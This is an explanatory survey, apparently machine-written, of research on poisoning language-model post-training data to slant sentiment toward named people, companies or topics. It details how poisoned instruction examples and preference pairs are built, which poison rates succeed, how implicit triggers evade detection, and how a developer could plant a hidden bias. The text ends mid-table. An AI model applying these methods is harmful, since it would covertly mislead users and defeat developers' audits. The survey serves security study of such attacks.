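# Steering a language model's sentiment toward named people, companies or topics through poisoned post-training data

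## What sentiment steering through training data is

Sentiment steering means making a language model's answers about a chosen person, company or subject more favourable or more hostile than they would otherwise be. One way to do this is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters examples in a developer's training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. Suppose a user asks a poisoned model to analyse Joe Biden's health care plan. The model calls the plan ambitious and then faults it for lacking detail, though the user did not ask for criticism. The same request about Donald Trump's plan gets an ordinary description.

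Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) introduced the attack with this example in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, then trained models that behave this way. They asked their models for an overview of Biden's stance on gun violence prevention. The clean model, trained without the poisoned examples, described him as a strong supporter of prevention with a comprehensive plan. The poisoned model listed similar measures, such as universal background checks and a ban on assault weapons, but added that many critics find them insufficient. GPT-4 rated the quality of the clean answer 8 out of 10 and the slanted one 7. The average drop across all the Biden questions was larger, from 7.3 to 5.3. Still, after reading the outputs, Yan and colleagues concluded that people would struggle to spot the bias without consulting outside sources.

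### Where poison enters post-training

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes two phases of building a chat model. Pre-training on very large text collections teaches the model language and general knowledge, and post-training adapts it to follow instructions and behave helpfully. Attackers can also plant a preference for one company over a competitor in the pre-training text, which *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines, but in post-training they have much less data to influence.

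Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to example instructions. For each example, training raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of the answer, given the words before it. The procedure does not check whether the answer is fair. If the data include enough negative answers to questions about a company, the model learns to answer negatively about that company in the same way that it learns to write a poem on request.

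According to *Value Drifts* (2025), a second stage typically follows and uses a different kind of data, called preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. Developers have two common ways to train a model on these pairs.

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Here the developer first trains a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, give the standard formula. If r(x, a) is the score for answer a to prompt x, then the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

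σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the recorded preferences. The language model then trains toward answers that the reward model scores highly. One common algorithm for that last step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the language model's weights using the scores. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a simpler one, Best-of-N: the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on the winners before the cycle repeats.

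The reward model can amplify the effect of poisoned data. If some poisoned pairs mark praise of Coca-Cola as the better answer, the reward model learns to score such praise highly. The language model is then trained to maximize that score on thousands of prompts that the attacker never wrote.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs but, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains, it needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. In place of a reward model's score, DPO uses a quantity that comes from the language model itself:

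β log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ).

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer a, π_ref(a | x) is the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to it, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from that copy. Training widens the gap in this quantity between the preferred answer and the rejected one, so a poisoned pair acts on the language model directly.

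*WildTrace* (2026) describes modern post-training recipes as combining SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, which gives an attacker several stages at which to poison one model. Public datasets make this easier. Preference pairs are expensive to collect because people have to judge the answers, so many developers use pairs that others have published.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines the poison rate as the number of poisoned training examples divided by the number of all training examples. The same attack on a preference dataset can have different poison rates depending on which examples are counted, so a rate means little without its denominator. In one of the *Best-of-Venom* experiments, the attacker adds 3,500 pairs to about 349,000, a poison rate of 1% of the preference pairs. Those 349,000 pairs share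 only about 39,000 prompts, and the SFT stage uses one answer per prompt, so the 2,000 poisoned answers that enter SFT make up 5.1% of the SFT examples.

### The implicit trigger

Yan and colleagues define the behaviour that the attacker wants by imagining a hidden instruction, which they call a virtual prompt. Let p be that instruction, for example "Describe Joe Biden negatively", and let T be the set of all prompts that discuss the target. The poisoned model M should answer a prompt x according to this rule:

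- if x belongs to T, M(x) is the response to x with p attached;
- if x does not belong to T, M(x) is the response to x alone.

The instruction p appears neither in what the user types nor in the poisoned examples, so the model has to learn it from the slant of the answers. The model also has to learn the boundary of T from the training examples. Nobody can list every prompt that discusses Joe Biden, so the attacker specifies the set by description ("discussing Joe Biden"). Only testing can show whether questions about a running mate or a rival fall inside it.

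A target that works this way is an implicit trigger, meaning that discussing it is enough to set off the planted behaviour, without a code word in the prompt. The idea has changed little since 2023. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study on detecting poisoned models, includes an attack in which the model turns negative whenever a particular named person comes up and otherwise behaves normally.

In a conventional backdoor attack, the model misbehaves when the prompt contains a fixed string, or code word. Some early attacks on language models used meaningless letters such as "cf", but ordinary words can also be used. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compared subject triggers with code-word triggers that included "lorry" and "balance". An unusual code word sets off the behaviour only when someone who knows the word puts it into a prompt, whereas anyone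 who asks about the target can unknowingly set off an implicit trigger. Fendley and colleagues use the term "identity trigger" for cases like the latter, in which the attacker leaves the prompt unaltered.

The word "backdoor" fits this attack only loosely. Yan and colleagues use it in their title but concede in a footnote that the attack is, strictly speaking, a "targeted poisoning attack". They keep "backdoor" because the attack still depends on a defined trigger scenario. They note that the trigger in mainstream backdoor research is not part of the prompt's core meaning, whereas here it is. A defence that searches prompts for out-of-place words would therefore miss a trigger such as a question about a health care plan.

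A bias with an implicit trigger also differs from one that appears on every prompt. AutoPoison, an attack Shu and colleagues published in 2023, is designed to make the model act as though one hidden instruction applied to all inputs. Yan and colleagues classify it as indiscriminate poisoning.

The *Best-of-Venom* attack is harder to classify. It has a target and a wanted tone, but no trigger. The attacker wants the model to mention the target more often, favourably or unfavourably, and the model may do so even when the prompt is unrelated. One poisoned model, asked for a question to put to colleagues at an all-hands meeting, suggested asking about their favourite thing about Antifa. This is sentiment steering, but it does not satisfy the piecewise rule above, and ordinary users would notice it much more easily. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be "over-aggressive"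 and suggest that an attacker might want mentions only on certain prompts.

### What the attacker can do

Most studies assume a weak attacker. Yan and colleagues assume the attacker can add a small amount of data to the instruction-tuning set but cannot control the training algorithm or the model once it is in use. They suggest the attacker might release a poisoned dataset and promote it until a developer adopts it, or sell annotation services and slip poisoned examples into the work. Baumgärtner and colleagues similarly assume the attacker can add pairs to the preference data but cannot decide how the developer uses them.

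*Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a study of how to audit fine-tuned models, assumes an attacker who cannot change the pre-trained model's weights, alter the training algorithm or control the order of the training data. The attacker also cannot see system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's text when it deploys a model.

Data poisoning differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts malicious text into the model's input while the model is in use. Poisoning happens before the model is released, and ordinary users then receive slanted answers without the attacker doing anything more.

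Experiments often make the attack easier than these descriptions suggest. Fendley and colleagues point out that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test the poison against it beforehand. An outsider would often have to guess which model the developer will train, what settings they will use and what other data they will include. Clean examples about the same target matter especially because they compete with the poisoned ones.

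The developer could also be the attacker, as Yan and colleagues note in a footnote. A company that wanted to sway public opinion could train a bias into its model, which would leave no written instruction to discover. If it put a biased instruction in the system prompt instead, users might extract it, as they sometimes do, and anyone who reviews the logs could find it.

Das and colleagues study only this version, in which the attacker fine-tunes a model and distributes it through a platform such as Hugging Face, where other people download and deploy it knowing little about how it was made. This attacker doesn't need to hide a few poisoned examples among many clean ones, so the study tests poison rates from 5% to 100% of the fine-tuning examples. An experiment at 50% is good evidence about a dishonest model builder but weak evidence about an outsider who can influence only a small fraction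 of someone else's dataset.

### Four ways to measure the effect

Papers on poisoning usually report an attack success rate, the share of test answers that show the planted behaviour. Fendley and colleagues define it more generally as the average of a success score between 0 and 1 over the test prompts, and they leave the definition of success to each study. Studies of sentiment steering have used four main definitions, so their percentages often measure different things.

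Yan and colleagues reported the percentage of each model's answers that had the tone the attacker wanted. They gave each model 200 open-ended prompts about the target, and a judge model (a language model that labels another model's answers) rated the sentiment toward the target from −5 to +5. They counted scores above zero as positive and scores below zero as negative.

This measure is easy to interpret, but it doesn't capture how strong the sentiment is. On the gun violence question, the clean model's answer scored +4 and the answer from a model steered in Biden's favour scored +5, but both count as positive, so the measure doesn't change. Favourable steering also has limited room to raise the percentage, because the clean model already answered 82.5% of the Biden prompts positively. Some prompts, such as the question of which president Biden served under as vice president, can hardly be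 answered with a slant, so even a very effective attack may stay well short of 100%.

An answer can also be gloomy without being hostile to the target. *ToxScreen* therefore counts a success only when the answer discusses the person and is negative about them. The study runs 60 prompts that mention the person and 100 control prompts that do not.

**Share of answers that mention the target in the wanted tone.** This measure suits *Best-of-Venom*, whose test prompts are general questions that don't ask about the target. It combines how often the model mentions the target with how it speaks of the target when it does. Baumgärtner and colleagues also report mentions separately, and the two figures can differ. In one case the poisoned model mentioned Planned Parenthood in 99.8% of answers but was negative about it in 75.2%. This measure has the opposite weakness to the first, because a model that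 never brings up the target unprompted will score near zero even if it would give a hostile answer to a direct question.

**Answers to "name your favourite" questions.** In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked their models 50 variants of "Name your favourite ____" and counted how often the answer was the target. A looser count also included closely related answers, such as "Christianity" and "Eastern Orthodoxy" when the target was Catholicism. They then asked for the models' least favourite things, because a model that had only learned to repeat the target's name would give it in answer to both kinds of question.

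Simple text matching can score these answers, so the method avoids the errors of a judge model, but it measures stated preference. A model might name the United Kingdom as its favourite country and still write an even-handed account of British foreign policy, which is the kind of answer most users ask for. The method could also miss a model that gives a neutral reply about favourites but slants its longer answers.

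**Mean score from a judge model.** Das and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate how negative each answer was on a scale from 0 to 10, divided the ratings by 10 and averaged the results. Unlike the first measure, this one distinguishes mild from severe criticism. But an average of 0.3 could come from mild criticism in every answer or from severe criticism in a minority of answers and none in the rest.

The scale also cannot show much favourable steering, because a neutral answer already contains little negativity and an enthusiastic one cannot score much lower. Das and colleagues' clean model already averaged 0.13. They caution that a more advanced judge would probably show the same relative trends but might assign different absolute scores.

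All of these measures except the favourite questions depend on a judge model, which can make mistakes. Baumgärtner and colleagues labelled 480 model outputs by hand and found that their judge was right on 90.2% of them. Its accuracy fell to 80.0% for the models steered toward hostility on HH-RLHF, one of their two preference datasets, so small differences between targets in that group are unreliable.

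A language model judging sentiment may make errors that depend on the target, such as reading the same sentence as more hostile when it names one politician than when it names another. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), researchers put different politicians' names into the same political sentences and asked language models to classify the sentiment toward the person named. The labels changed significantly with the names in every model tested. The researchers found that replacing the names with plausible fictional ones was an effective remedy.

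Comparing the poisoned model with the clean model under the same judge removes part of this distortion, because the judge's leaning affects the scores of both. Comparing raw figures across studies doesn't remove it, and the figures may also measure different things. Yan and colleagues found that 44.5% of their poisoned model's answers about Biden were negative. When Das and colleagues repeated the attack on a different model, one setting gave a mean negativity score of 0.45. The first figure is the share of answers that were negative, while the second is the average of how negative the answers were.

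## Experiments that poison instruction data

Researchers were slanting a model's output on a single subject before chatbots came into wide use. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) worked with models that summarize, translate or continue a text. For example, they trained a summarizer to write favourable summaries of news articles that mentioned a chosen name and ordinary summaries of other articles. Earlier backdoor attacks made a model give a wrong answer, such as labelling a hostile review positive. Because an article has many acceptable summaries, an attacker can instead push the model toward one that is slanted but still summarizes the article.

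Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov called this a meta-backdoor. The model's output must do the user's task and also meet a condition the attacker chose, such as a positive rating from a sentiment classifier. Both are possible only if the task allows more than one good answer, because replacing the only right answer would make the output wrong.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also saw an obstacle to planting the slant through training data alone. The model would need slanted summaries to imitate, and in 2021 the attacker would have had to write them by hand, without a model that could generate them. So they changed the training process itself. They fed the summarizer's output into a sentiment classifier and trained the summarizer to raise the classifier's score, which shifted its choice of words without fixing any particular phrase. Performance on the attacker's condition rose by 20 to 30%, while standard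 accuracy scores stayed about the same. An attacker could then use the model's output to poison someone else's training data.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, also attacked through the data alone, but on a simpler task. They wanted a model to treat any text containing a chosen phrase as positive. Their training data held about 500 examples from each of ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, and they put poisoned examples into five of them. To test the attack, they inserted "James Bond" into negative texts from thirteen other classification tasks and counted how often the model called the texts positive.

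A model of 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond after training on 100 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the training examples. Each poisoned example was a hostile sentence about James Bond falsely labelled as positive. To fit such an example, the model has to treat the name as a sign of positive sentiment strong enough to outweigh the rest of the sentence. Wan and colleagues also tried correctly labelled poisoned examples, which a human checker would let through. The error rate was 55.6% with 100 of these and 77.6% with 400. The attack worked even for the phrase "this talentless actor", which is itself negative.

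The association formed gradually. The error rate for the falsely labelled examples was 21.4% after two passes over the training data and 92.8% after ten. Larger models also learned the association more readily, but this effect levelled off once almost every answer was wrong.

The James Bond attack isn't a meta-backdoor in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's sense, because it makes a classifier give plainly wrong answers, such as calling a threat against James Bond fans harmless. But it showed that an association learned from a hundred examples across five datasets carries over to tasks that the model never trained on.

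### How virtual prompt injection works

Yan and colleagues combined the two ideas by using only a small number of training examples to plant a slant that leaves the answer valid. By 2023, slanted examples were no longer hard to produce, because a chat model would write them on request.

For their attack, virtual prompt injection, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write varied requests about the target. To each request they attached a hidden instruction to subtly shift the tone toward the target where appropriate, and another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the answers. They then deleted the hidden instruction and paired each original request with its slanted answer, so the result looked like any other training example.

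The main experiments attacked Alpaca 7B, a version of Meta's Llama model that learned to follow instructions from about 52,000 examples. Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of those examples, or 1%, with poisoned ones. text-davinci-003 wrote both the clean and the poisoned answers, so they differed in slant but not much in style. The researchers tested the model on 200 new requests about each target, excluding any that closely resembled a training request.

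Negative answers rose from 0 to 44.5% for Joe Biden, from 6 to 72% for OpenAI and from 10 to 32% for abortion. Yan and colleagues ran several comparisons alongside the attack, with these shares of negative answers:

| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Alpaca trained on the same requests with unslanted answers | 0.5% | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| Clean Alpaca with the instruction written in the prompt | 11.0% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
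| Alpaca trained on the slant with random requests | 10.5% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca poisoned by virtual prompt injection | 44.5% | 72.0% | 32.0% |
| text-davinci-003 with the instruction in the prompt | 44.0% | 76.5% | 34.0% |

The model trained on unslanted answers about Biden did not become more critical of him, so the effect must come from the slant rather than from extra training on the topic.

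Poisoning worked much better than telling the clean model to be negative because Alpaca 7B is small and follows requests for a subtle change of tone poorly. The poisoned version doesn't need to interpret such a request, because SFT trains it to reproduce answers that a more capable model has already slanted. On all three targets, it scored within five points of text-davinci-003 with the negative instruction. The 32% result for abortion is therefore stronger than it looks beside 72%, since text-davinci-003 reached only 34%.

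### Why the model learns a rule about the subject

SFT trains a model only to predict the example answers, so in principle Alpaca could have fitted the 520 poisoned examples by memorizing them or by becoming more negative on every topic. Becoming more negative on every topic would make it worse at predicting the other 99% of the answers. Memorizing would not change its answers to new requests, which Yan and colleagues used to test it.

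The poisoned requests varied in wording and in what they asked for, but all concerned the same subject. Changing how it talks about that subject makes the model better at predicting all 520 poisoned answers and no worse at predicting the rest. Yan and colleagues describe this as the model inferring the deleted instruction, since that instruction connects the requests to the answers. Poisoning hardly changed the model's answers about other public figures, which fits this account.

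The run with random requests tests the account more directly. It uses the AutoPoison method, which Shu, Wang and colleagues designed for a different purpose in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023). They took ordinary requests on any subject, had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them with a hidden instruction to mention McDonald's, and then removed the instruction. Models trained on these examples mentioned McDonald's in unrelated answers. One model proposed a McDonald's theme when asked for ideas for a fun dinner party.

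Yan and colleagues kept that procedure but substituted their own instruction about tone. Only 10.5% of the resulting model's answers about Biden were negative, compared with 44.5% when the same number of poisoned examples were all about him. Most random requests have nothing to do with Biden, so an instruction to criticize him where appropriate would usually leave the answer unchanged, and the poisoned data would contain few examples of the behaviour. The comparison shows the value of choosing requests about the target, but it is little evidence of how well AutoPoison does what Shu and colleagues designed it to do.

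Poisoned examples have less effect when the training data also contain unslanted examples about the target. Alpaca's clean data had only seven requests that mentioned Biden, so Yan and colleagues added unslanted answers about him while holding the poisoned examples at 0.5% of the SFT examples. Without the additions, 44.5% of the model's answers were negative. This fell to 21.5% with as many unslanted examples as poisoned ones, and to 13.0% with twice as many. A developer whose dataset already covers a famous politician well would probably see a smaller effect than the paper's main result, but a little-known company would not have this protection.

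### What the slant costs in quality

The poisoned models handled general requests about as well as the clean Alpaca. On a general test set, GPT-4 rated the clean model 5.1 out of 10 and the poisoned versions between 5.0 and 5.2. A developer who ran only that kind of test would not notice the poisoning.

The poisoned model's answers to requests about the target scored lower for quality. Besides the two-point drop for Biden, the score fell from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion. Yan and colleagues found nearly the same losses when they gave text-davinci-003 the instruction openly: 2.1 points for Biden, 2.4 for OpenAI and 0.8 for abortion. The scores therefore fell because GPT-4 marked answers down for being slanted, not because poisoning had damaged the model's general ability to write about these subjects.

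The attack is therefore easier to detect than the general scores suggest, at least for someone who already suspects a particular target. Larger shifts in sentiment also came with larger losses in quality, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden would have to accept a weaker slant.

### Larger and newer models

Yan and colleagues switched to LoRA to test larger models. LoRA needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The largest model was no more resistant to poisoning than the smallest. At a poison rate of 1%, the share of negative answers about Biden was 33.0% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 40.5% in the 65-billion-parameter model. For abortion, the share was 16.0% in the smaller model and 28.0% in the larger one.

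In the smallest model, the effect of poisoning also depended on the training method. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 32.0% negative answers about abortion, while LoRA produced 16.0%, only 3.5 percentage points above the clean model's 12.5%.

Yan and colleagues also attacked a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Afterwards, 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

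Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, extended this to 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had unintentional poisoning in mind, where a company trains a model on news articles without noticing that the articles lean one way. Their poisoned examples, though, resemble Yan and colleagues' in form. Each is a question about Biden with a hostile answer, which Claude 3 wrote in the manner of a Fox News personality. They put 25 to 100 of these in a training set of 5,000, or 0.5 to 2% of the SFT examples.

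Across this experiment and two others on different harmful behaviours, larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster. In the Gemma 2 family, larger models probably learned it more slowly. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o acquired a significant bias against Biden, while the company's moderation system blocked GPT-4o mini after fine-tuning.

Bowen and colleagues tested poisoning under conditions that favored the attack. Their clean examples were book passages split in two, with the model supplying the second half. Almost nothing in the data taught the model to answer political questions fairly, so little counteracted the hostile answers. A partisan television voice is also much easier to spot than the measured criticism in Yan and colleagues' examples.

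The evidence on instruction data was still thin when Fendley and colleagues searched the literature for their 2025 review. They found only four papers that used instruction tuning to plant what they call concept poisons, a category that also includes fixed trigger phrases.

### One named person, six models

*ToxScreen* (2026) applied the attack to current open models. The researchers chose Elon Musk as the target and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write both the requests and the negative answers. They covered eight kinds of request, including comparisons, historical questions and requests that mention Musk only in passing. They also added matching requests about other subjects, paired with neutral answers, to show the model that the slant applies only to Musk. Yan and colleagues had relied on Alpaca's ordinary data for this.

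The poisoned models were negative in 55 to 100% of the answers that discussed Musk:

| Model | Parameters | Negative when Musk is discussed | Negative on control requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 63% | 0% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 92% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 97% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 100% | 0% |

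These rates are much higher than the 44.5% that Yan and colleagues reached for Biden, but the conditions favoured the attack more. For most *ToxScreen* models, poisoned examples made up 10% of the full training mix, ten times the share in Alpaca, and the researchers reported the strongest version of the attack for each model. The rates show no steady trend with model size, although each size comes from a different model or family, so the models also differ in other ways.

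The near-zero figures for control requests show that the models rarely attacked Musk when the request didn't mention him, but not whether their answers about other people stayed neutral. Only answers that discuss Musk can count as successes, so most answers to the control requests could not count, whatever their tone.

The published rates also lack a comparison with a clean model answering the same questions about Musk. This baseline can vary widely between people. The clean Alpaca gave no negative answers about Biden, but 35.5% of its answers about Donald Trump were negative. A clean model may well criticize Musk some of the time, in which case poisoning accounts for only part of the 55 to 100%. The main text also names Llama 3 8B as the judge, while an appendix names Claude Haiku 4.5 for the headline rates.

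Even so, ordinary criticism of Musk can't easily explain why four of six models were negative about him in 92 to 100% of answers. The same researchers also tried to make models negative about everything whenever a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. That attack succeeded only 5% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% on the 70-billion-parameter one, the same two models that were negative about Musk in 92% and 100% of answers. Evidently, a subject can work as a trigger in models where a chosen word or phrase fails.

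### When the model writes its own poisoned answers

A 2026 result from Das and colleagues seems to contradict all of this. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with the same three targets that Yan and colleagues had used. GPT-4 wrote the slanted answers for one set of runs, labelled VPI, and Llama 2 itself wrote them for another, labelled SFT. Both sets use supervised fine-tuning, and the labels don't show that one of the main differences is which model wrote the answers.

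The table gives the mean negativity scores that GPT-5-nano assigned to the answers. The clean model scored 0.13 on every target. GPT-5-nano saw only the answer and rated its overall negativity, so a sombre answer could score high without being hostile to the target.

| Poison rate (share of fine-tuning examples) | Who wrote the answers | Abortion | Joe Biden | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Llama 2 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
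| 5% | GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 50% | Llama 2 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 50% | GPT-4 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 100% | Llama 2 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 100% | GPT-4 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

At 5%, GPT-4's answers had a large effect, but Llama 2's own answers had almost no effect. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 also showed little effect from its own answers at 5%, scoring 0.14 to 0.16 compared with clean scores of 0.10 to 0.14. At 100%, it scored 0.30 or higher on every target.

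At 100% poisoning, when every training answer was slanted, the answers Llama 2 wrote worked as well as GPT-4's for Biden and abortion and better for OpenAI. This counts against Das and colleagues' conjecture that GPT-4, as the more capable model, wrote better training data. A model trained only on mild or clumsy criticism would be unlikely to score so high, so Llama 2 had evidently written plenty of negative material, but the trained model didn't learn from it when clean examples were mixed in.

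Other experiments also suggest that the poisoned answers need not come from a stronger model. Shu and colleagues had both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much smaller Llama 2 Chat 13B write their McDonald's answers and found a comparable effect. This is only partial evidence, because inserting a brand name takes less skill than slanting an argument. Bowen and colleagues' results are more relevant, because GPT-4o acquired a bias from answers written by Claude 3, which was not clearly the more capable model.

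A more promising explanation is that the answers must be unfamiliar to the model. SFT changes a model most where it assigns low probability to the next word of the example. Llama 2 already assigns high probability to most of the wording in an answer it wrote, so only the slanted parts would change it much. GPT-4's wording differs from Llama 2's throughout, so its answers would change the model more. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the slanted answers also came from a model other than the one being trained. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Das and colleagues measured the probability Llama 2 assigned to some of the training answers, but only to compare positive answers with negative ones.

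The two sets of runs also differed in their training settings, not just in which model wrote the answers. For the GPT-4 answers, Das and colleagues used Yan and colleagues' code and settings, which in the original study meant three passes over the data in batches of 128 examples. For Llama 2's own answers, they used two passes in batches of two, with a learning rate five times as high. Such choices can matter a lot. Wan and colleagues' attack was still weak after two passes, and switching to LoRA halved the share of negative answers about abortion in Yan and colleagues' experiments. It is hard to say how the differences affected the results here, since the runs on Llama 2's answers had fewer passes, but smaller batches and a higher learning rate would normally make a model learn more from each pass.

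The clean examples may also have affected the results. In the runs with self-written poison, Llama 2 also wrote the clean examples, so they repeated its usual even-handed manner. That might explain why the slant appeared only when there were no clean examples and was absent when half the data was clean. But Yan and colleagues' poison worked even when 99% of the data was clean, so clean examples alone don't cancel a slant.

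Das and colleagues' results therefore show only that one combination of self-written answers, self-written clean data and training settings failed, not that small amounts of poison fail in ordinary SFT. Separating the causes would require training on GPT-4's answers with the settings that Das and colleagues used for Llama 2's, and on Llama 2's answers with Yan and colleagues' settings. Das and colleagues ran neither experiment.

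## Experiments that poison reward-model training

Poisoned instruction data gives the model slanted answers to copy. Poisoned preference pairs can also act less directly, by changing how a reward model scores answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues published the fullest test of this in 2024.

### How a preference gets into the reward model

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability of a preference with the formula σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

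Suppose the data mark a as the better answer. The loss for that pair, which training tries to make small, is

−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)).

If both answers get the same score, the reward model gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The gradient that widens the gap is proportional to one minus the probability, so the reward model learns most from the pairs it gets wrong. At first, these include pairs that mark an odd, promotional answer as the better one.

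The reward model's loss depends on which answer won, not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) treat this as a basic weakness of RLHF. The reward model has to learn from many pairs what the winning answers have in common. If praise of Coca-Cola often appears in winning answers and almost nowhere else, scoring that praise highly is an easy way to reduce the loss. Doing so barely affects the loss on clean pairs, because Coca-Cola hardly ever comes up in them.

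### How the language model picks it up

Best-of-N training trains the language model only on the answers that the reward model scores highest. If the reward model gives higher scores to praise of Coca-Cola, that praise will be more common among the selected answers than among all the answers generated. Training on the selected answers makes the language model praise Coca-Cola more often, so the reward model has more such answers to select from in the next round.

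PPO has no such winners. It adjusts the language model to increase

(average reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π, π_ref and β play the same roles as in DPO, and KL measures how far the model's answers have moved from the frozen copy's. In theory, the best possible model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(a | x) · e^(r(x, a)/β). If the reward model adds a bonus of c points to answers that praise the target, and the answers are otherwise equal in score, the odds of praise rise by a factor of e^(c/β).

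That factor can be very large when β is small, but it multiplies whatever probability the model started with. In practice, PPO also learns only from answers the model writes during training. A reward model can therefore do little to promote a behaviour that the language model almost never shows.

### The design of Best-of-Venom

Baumgärtner and colleagues chose six targets: Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. In separate runs, they tried to make a model favourable or hostile to each target, using each of two public preference datasets, for 24 combinations in all. They used about 44,000 pairs from the helpfulness portion of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which contains conversations with an assistant. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains questions and answers from Reddit, with preferences inferred from users' votes.

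The reward model was FLAN-T5 XL, with 3 billion parameters, and the language model was FLAN-T5 XXL, with 11 billion. To make the poisoned pairs, the researchers used PaLM 2 to rewrite good answers so that they mentioned the target in a chosen tone. They chose the prompts at random from the datasets, so most had nothing to do with the target. For example, one Reddit user wanted the name of a German bread, and the poisoned answer listed several breads and then recommended Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine.

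The poisoned data contained three kinds of pair:

- An answer with the wanted mention beats the answer that had lost in the original data. This teaches the reward model to like mentions of the target.
- An answer with the wanted mention beats one that mentions the target in the opposite tone. This teaches it that the tone matters.
- The original losing answer beats a mention in the opposite tone. This teaches it that a poor answer that leaves the target out is better than one with the wrong slant.

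The pairs about tone were essential. When the researchers left them out, the reward model learned to reward mentions of the target, mostly regardless of what the answer said about it, so an attacker seeking praise for the target could have ended up with a model that also rewarded insults. The model scored a good original answer above one that mentioned the target in the wrong tone only 0.6% of the time on HH-RLHF and 2.0% on SHP.

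Because planted answers also entered the SFT data, the language model had already imitated some of them before the reward model scored anything.

### What the reward models learned

The table shows how often the reward models made each choice, averaged over the targets and both tones.

| The reward model preferred | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, clean | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
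| The better original answer to the worse one | 71.8% | 71.8% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| The planted answer to the better original answer | 22.2% | 87.8% | 64.7% | 89.8% |
| The planted answer to a mention in the opposite tone | 49.7% | 91.9% | 49.3% | 91.7% |
| The better original answer to a mention in the opposite tone | 77.8% | 78.7% | 35.3% | 70.9% |

Accuracy on clean pairs did not change, so a developer running the usual check would have found nothing wrong. Yet the poisoned reward models chose the planted answer over the best original one in 88 to 90% of cases, even though the training data paired planted answers with original losers and never with the best answers. The planted preference overrode the preference for good answers that the models had learned from the clean data.

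Compared with clean reward models, poisoning raised the preference for planted answers by about 66 percentage points on HH-RLHF. The increase on SHP was only 25 points, because the clean reward model already chose the planted answer in nearly two-thirds of cases. Reward models can also have leanings that nobody planted. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined how reward models score opinions on controversial subjects and found that they matched the views of several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

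Length alone does not explain the poisoned reward model's preferences. In HH-RLHF, the planted answer was longer than the best original one in 76.8% of pairs, since fitting an extra mention into a short reply makes it longer. But the answers with the wrong tone were longer than the originals just as often, and the poisoned reward model still rejected them 78.7% of the time, so it must have learned something about what the answers said.

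### Three rounds of selection

Baumgärtner and colleagues then ran three rounds of Best-of-N with 32 answers per prompt. They called an attack successful if the wanted mentions increased over the rounds and appeared for at least 10% of test prompts by the end. By that standard, 18 of the 24 combinations succeeded. These seven show the range:

| Dataset | Target and tone | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
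|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Refugees, favourable | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
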